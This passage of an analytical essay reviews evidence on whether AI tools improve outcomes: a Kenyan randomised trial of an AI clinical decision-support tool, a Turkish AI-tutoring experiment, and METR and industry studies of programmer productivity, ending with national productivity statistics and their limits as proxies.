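The later trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

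The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned transfer to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, and death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing which group the clinician was in. There were 102 failures among 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 among 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

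Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease that wasn't statistically significant. The decrease appears only after the adjustment; the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. There was good reason to adjust, because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, which makes the raw comparison unfair if some clinics treat sicker patients. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Still, an apparent benefit that depends on a statistical model deserves more caution than one visible in the raw counts.

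The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, and a halving lies just outside the interval. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that the tool halves failures, but the tool could still prevent a quarter of them, or none.

The family physicians also reviewed 2,000 sets of notes and again favoured the AI group, whose odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for both diagnosis and treatment plan. Yet the trial found no clear improvement in specific kinds of care, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or diagnosing high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved a few hundred patients or fewer, so they could have missed real improvements. Still, these results are a reason to question how much of the better rating reflects better care.

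Clinicians were also free to ignore the advice, and this time they had no extra incentives to follow it. The physicians rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the 1,000, partly followed 57.3% and rejected the rest. The rollout may have weakened the comparison too. During it, clinicians with the tool had begun to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests that they were learning from it. Any who joined the trial's control group may have kept those habits.

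Agweyu and colleagues conclude that AI assistance "was safe". Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. But with no attributed events among 4,693 patients, the upper confidence bound on the rate of serious harm from the tool is about 1 in 1,600. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean about 250 serious harms annually. The researchers caution that the trial couldn't detect rare severe harms, which describes the evidence better than "safe" does.

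The researchers considered extending the trial to measure deaths and hospital admissions, but decided against it because it would have needed more than 100,000 patients. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told Michigan Public the number was 139,000. Michigan Public also reported that a clinician found a baby's heart defect after a yellow warning, and would otherwise have sent the child home. The baby probably benefited, but cases like this, and cases in which the tool did serious harm, could be too rare to change an average in a trial of 9,691 patients.

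### When a proxy gets the direction wrong

In Kenya, the proxy outcome improved, but the effect on patients remained uncertain. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a school experiment in Turkey in which the real outcome got worse even though the proxy improved. Nearly a thousand high school students practised maths. Some classes used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and was designed to give hints instead of answers. The rest had no AI. All the students then took an exam without help.

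| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Students tended to rely too heavily on GPT Base, so they solved more problems during practice but learned less from them. Practice scores are normally some evidence of learning because students have to do the work themselves. With the chatbot, higher scores no longer meant more learning, so a school that looked only at practice scores would have wrongly concluded that the tool helped its students learn.

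The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of the harm but didn't measurably raise exam scores. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Tech & Learning that he had expected students using GPT Tutor to do better than the control group. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) reports a later experiment by Sungu with Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues. Its most encouraging results on a delayed test came when students used an AI tutor within a program that had them practise until they mastered each skill, but these gains were only marginally significant.

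The Center for Global Development warns in its playbook that no single early measure reliably predicts a long-term outcome. It suggests combining several early measures into a formula, called a "surrogate index", that predicts the outcome. The formula is useful only if it still holds once people have the new tool. For example, a formula based on students who practised without AI would have wrongly predicted excellent exam results for students who used either chatbot.

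Penda partly checked whether its early measure, unresolved warnings, reflected clinicians' errors. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with a green tick. But for the tests that clinicians ordered, the final colour had almost no relation to the error rate. Nobody has shown that unresolved warnings predict which patients stay ill.

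### Whether trials are too slow

The usual objection to trials like the one at Penda is that the product changes before the results arrive. The Penda trial used GPT-4o, and its results appeared on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6. Agweyu and colleagues call the results a benchmark for their time, since newer models will probably reason better.

But the trial itself was quick, with 12 weeks of enrolment and another two of follow-up. The researchers submitted the paper about five months later, and the journal took roughly six more months to review and publish it. Faster reporting would have removed most of the delay without weakening the evidence.

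An old trial may still be relevant after a new model comes out. Both versions of AI Consult that researchers studied ran on GPT-4o, and much of the improvement between them was in the timing of the advice and Penda's effort to get clinicians to use it. Clinicians might trust a better model more, or they might still ignore its better advice. Penda would have to test it in the clinics to find out.

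The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* calls for a continuous cycle of deployment, evaluation and improvement instead of one-off studies, so that evaluation keeps up with changes to the product. IDinsight, a research organisation that helped publish the playbook, suggests starting with an impact evaluation once the product works properly. Developers would then compare new versions in quick experiments, using proxy measures where necessary, and repeat the impact evaluation when the product had changed enough.

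The Turkish results fit that sequence well. A quick experiment using practice scores would have correctly ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, but it would have been wrong about how both chatbots compared with no AI, which is what the impact evaluation measures. This is a single case, and a proxy could also rank two versions wrongly, for example if one made it easier to copy answers. Developers would need to recheck the proxy whenever they changed something that might affect how people use the tool.

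The playbook also recommends recording which version each person used and keeping a hold-out group of people who continue without the tool while others receive each update. Comparing the two groups tests whether patients do better in clinics that have the tool and keep it up to date, rather than whether GPT-4o helped patients in the spring of 2025. That is closer to what a health ministry needs to know before buying the tool.

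A hold-out group at Penda alone would still have too few clinicians to detect a small benefit. But Mateen is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. If those systems introduced it in random order and followed up patients in the same way, they could supply the 800 or more clinicians such a trial needs.

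## Programming assistants: claims of higher productivity

Researchers who study programmers usually have far more data than the Kenyan trial did, because programmers' tools record almost every edit, review and release, but it is hard to decide what to count. In one 2026 study, programmers who adopted AI tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code but made only 30% more releases, and total use of new apps did not rise. A company could cite any of these results as AI's effect on productivity.

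### Time per task

The most direct measure of productivity is how long a job takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 programmers, who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

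The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't seem more productive by splitting one job into three or by writing longer code.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, although they had forecast that it would cut the time by 24% and believed after the study that it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, their forecast was 46 minutes, their later estimate was 48, and the measured time was 71. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 37 minutes.

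The slowdown itself is now mainly of historical interest. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before, and they were working on code they knew extremely well. The confidence interval ranged from tasks taking 2% longer to 39% longer, so the true slowdown may have been tiny.

The trial's finding about self-reports has held up better. Even at the bottom of that interval, AI saved no time, yet the programmers thought it had saved them 20%. METR's measurements came from the hours the programmers recorded for each task, so they weren't necessarily bad at tracking time. They misjudged the comparison with working without AI, and nobody had done the same task both ways. A survey in which programmers say that AI saves them 20% of their time is therefore weak evidence that it saves any.

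Programmers who use AI may also not notice the time it takes from their colleagues. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a 2025 report in which most programmers felt more productive, but records of their work showed that reviews of their code were taking much longer.

### When programmers won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

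By then, however, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

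One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a programmer has one task like that and nine others that take two hours either way. AI cuts the total time by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer doesn't submit the long task, the experiment will show no benefit.

METR therefore thinks that AI probably saved more time than its estimates suggest, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, deliberately made assumptions favourable to AI about the missing programmers and tasks, and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. It had to base them on the programmers and tasks METR did observe, and the missing ones may have been quite different.

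In November 2026 METR tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that Fable 5 helps more than Opus 4.6 on this task, but since nobody worked without AI, the pilot couldn't measure how much either model helped.

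### A company that ordered its programmers to double their output

Researchers can also avoid the problem of refusals by studying what programmers do in their ordinary jobs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product.

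The average active developer's monthly pull requests doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But the order to double them could itself explain the increase, because developers under that pressure can split their work into smaller pieces, work longer hours or submit changes that nobody needs.

To separate the effect of AI from that of the order, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. Everyone faced the same target, so any effect it had on all developers should cancel out. By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling reflects changes across the whole company, which could include the order.

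The evidence mostly suggests that the gain didn't come from splitting work into smaller pull requests or from overwork. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Padding is harder to rule out, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code, and a longer change isn't necessarily more useful. Some developers may also have started using AI in the same month they began trying to meet the target. Two stricter statistical methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the 0.05 threshold. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

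The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which counts against the fear that AI was filling the product with obviously broken code. But people undo a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

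Other data are less reassuring about quality. According to *Vibe Coding*, in records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than individual output. He and colleagues had no data on incidents, so their company could have had the same problem without the study detecting it.

Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, also rose as people used it more, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, which is small compared with an engineer's pay but doesn't include the reviewers' time.

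The company was unusually favourable for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, and He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The result for older collections fits METR's finding that AI did not help experts on mature projects in early 2025.

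### From lines of code to software that people use

A merged pull request is still only a proxy for useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately.

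The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a programmer supervises, and agents that work alone. The last column shows how much of the gain in one row remains in the next.

| What the researchers counted | With AI, for every 100 before | Share of the previous row's gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,730 | – |
| Files edited | 390 | 18% |
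| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 280 | 62% |
| Pull requests | 250 | 83% |
| Projects worked on | 150 | 33% |
| Releases | 130 | 60% |

The gain shrinks most between lines of code and files, and between pull requests and projects. The first drop is a good reason to ignore claims based on lines of code. The second removes two-thirds of the remaining gain. The same tools can therefore raise programmers' activity by 180% and their releases by 30%.

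The increase in releases may understate the gain in productivity. If pull requests rise to 2.5 times their earlier level and releases to 1.3 times, the average release contains almost twice as many pull requests and may be a bigger improvement. The comparison is rough because the figure for releases covers only developers who had published one shortly before adopting AI, which excludes anyone who used AI to release a first program.

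The pattern spans too many developers to be explained by a single employer's order, but people may adopt a new tool because they are about to start a busy project. To address this, Demirer and colleagues required the matched developers to be active on the same date in the previous year, and ran the same analysis on two tools that don't use AI. Those tools appeared to have very small effects, so busy periods probably don't explain much of the result.

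The researchers then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 on all of them except SourceForge, where it changed little. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not risen on any of the four. This evidence is weaker than the matched study because it compares periods without a control group. It also doesn't measure income, which could rise even if the number of users stayed the same.

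### Why the gain shrinks

One explanation is that people can't review and release code as fast as AI writes it. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a study of more than 700 companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard. After introducing AI agents, the companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from about seven days to ten and a half, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often.

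Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number or size of the tasks and major features the companies completed. This makes it less likely that the extra code went into bigger improvements, although a non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest gain.

Demirer and colleagues use a model to show how severe such a bottleneck can be. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next step, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean no substitution at all. If AI multiplies the incoming code by A and people's effort stays the same, the output of the next step is multiplied by:

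1 / ∛(θ/A³ + 1 − θ)

Here θ measures how strongly output responds to a small increase in code. If θ is 0.5, 1% more code gives 0.5% more output, doubling the code gives 21% more, and even an unlimited supply gives only 26% more. If this is right, a model that writes code faster would add little, while one that could reliably review code might add a lot.

Another explanation is that much of the extra software isn't very useful. That would explain why a growing share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience. But users may instead be slow to discover good new apps, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which is the case. Slow review and software of little use could both be part of the explanation, since a company could have long review queues for software that nobody wants.

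The benefits may also take time to appear. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' output was about 1.5 times its pre-AI level three months after they started using AI, and twice the pre-AI level after nine months. A short trial would miss most of such a gain. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) notes that many of the companies in the Harvard study were still adjusting how they used agents. Delay is a reasonable explanation for disappointing results for now, but it can excuse any such result unless its supporters say when the benefits should appear.

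Finally, the data leave out some of what programmers produce. Demirer and colleagues had no data on software that businesses use internally, and counting use of new apps misses improvements to old ones.

AI research may be one field where final output has grown a great deal. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This is strong evidence against the idea that gains in coding always disappear before they reach the final product. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how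 METR reached its conclusion. More capable models are also not, by themselves, evidence that people are better off.

### Productivity across the economy

If AI made many kinds of workers more productive, the gain should eventually appear in national statistics. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026), an economist and former White House adviser, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These figures reflect extra spending, not more output per hour of work. Furman sees some signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large".

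Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, is more optimistic. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that he believes US productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the country is entering a "harvest phase". On this view, productivity follows a J-curve, dipping while companies learn to use a new technology and rising afterwards.

The disagreement is partly about what caused the recent productivity growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most of the pickup in productivity growth came before generative AI spread, although they expect large effects later. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that adjusts for how much equipment companies use and how hard they work their staff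 and machines. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. RAND, however, points out that GDP largely overlooks free digital services such as chatbots, so official figures may understate the benefit.

Brynjolfsson has made a testable prediction. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, he has bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) gives a rate of about 1.5% for the 2010s.

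The bet is a poor test of AI's effect, though. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a July 2026 article in the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported Furman's calculation that productivity growth had averaged 2.1% since the end of 2019. If that figure matches the measure in the bet, Brynjolfsson would win with growth of only about 1.3% a year from now on. He could therefore win even if productivity grew more slowly than it did before generative AI existed. Furman estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019.

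National statistics are even less suited to testing the narrower claim that AI makes programmers more productive. If programmers produced 1.5% of a country's output and AI raised their output by 30%, total output would rise by less than half a percent. Spread over several years, that gain would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.
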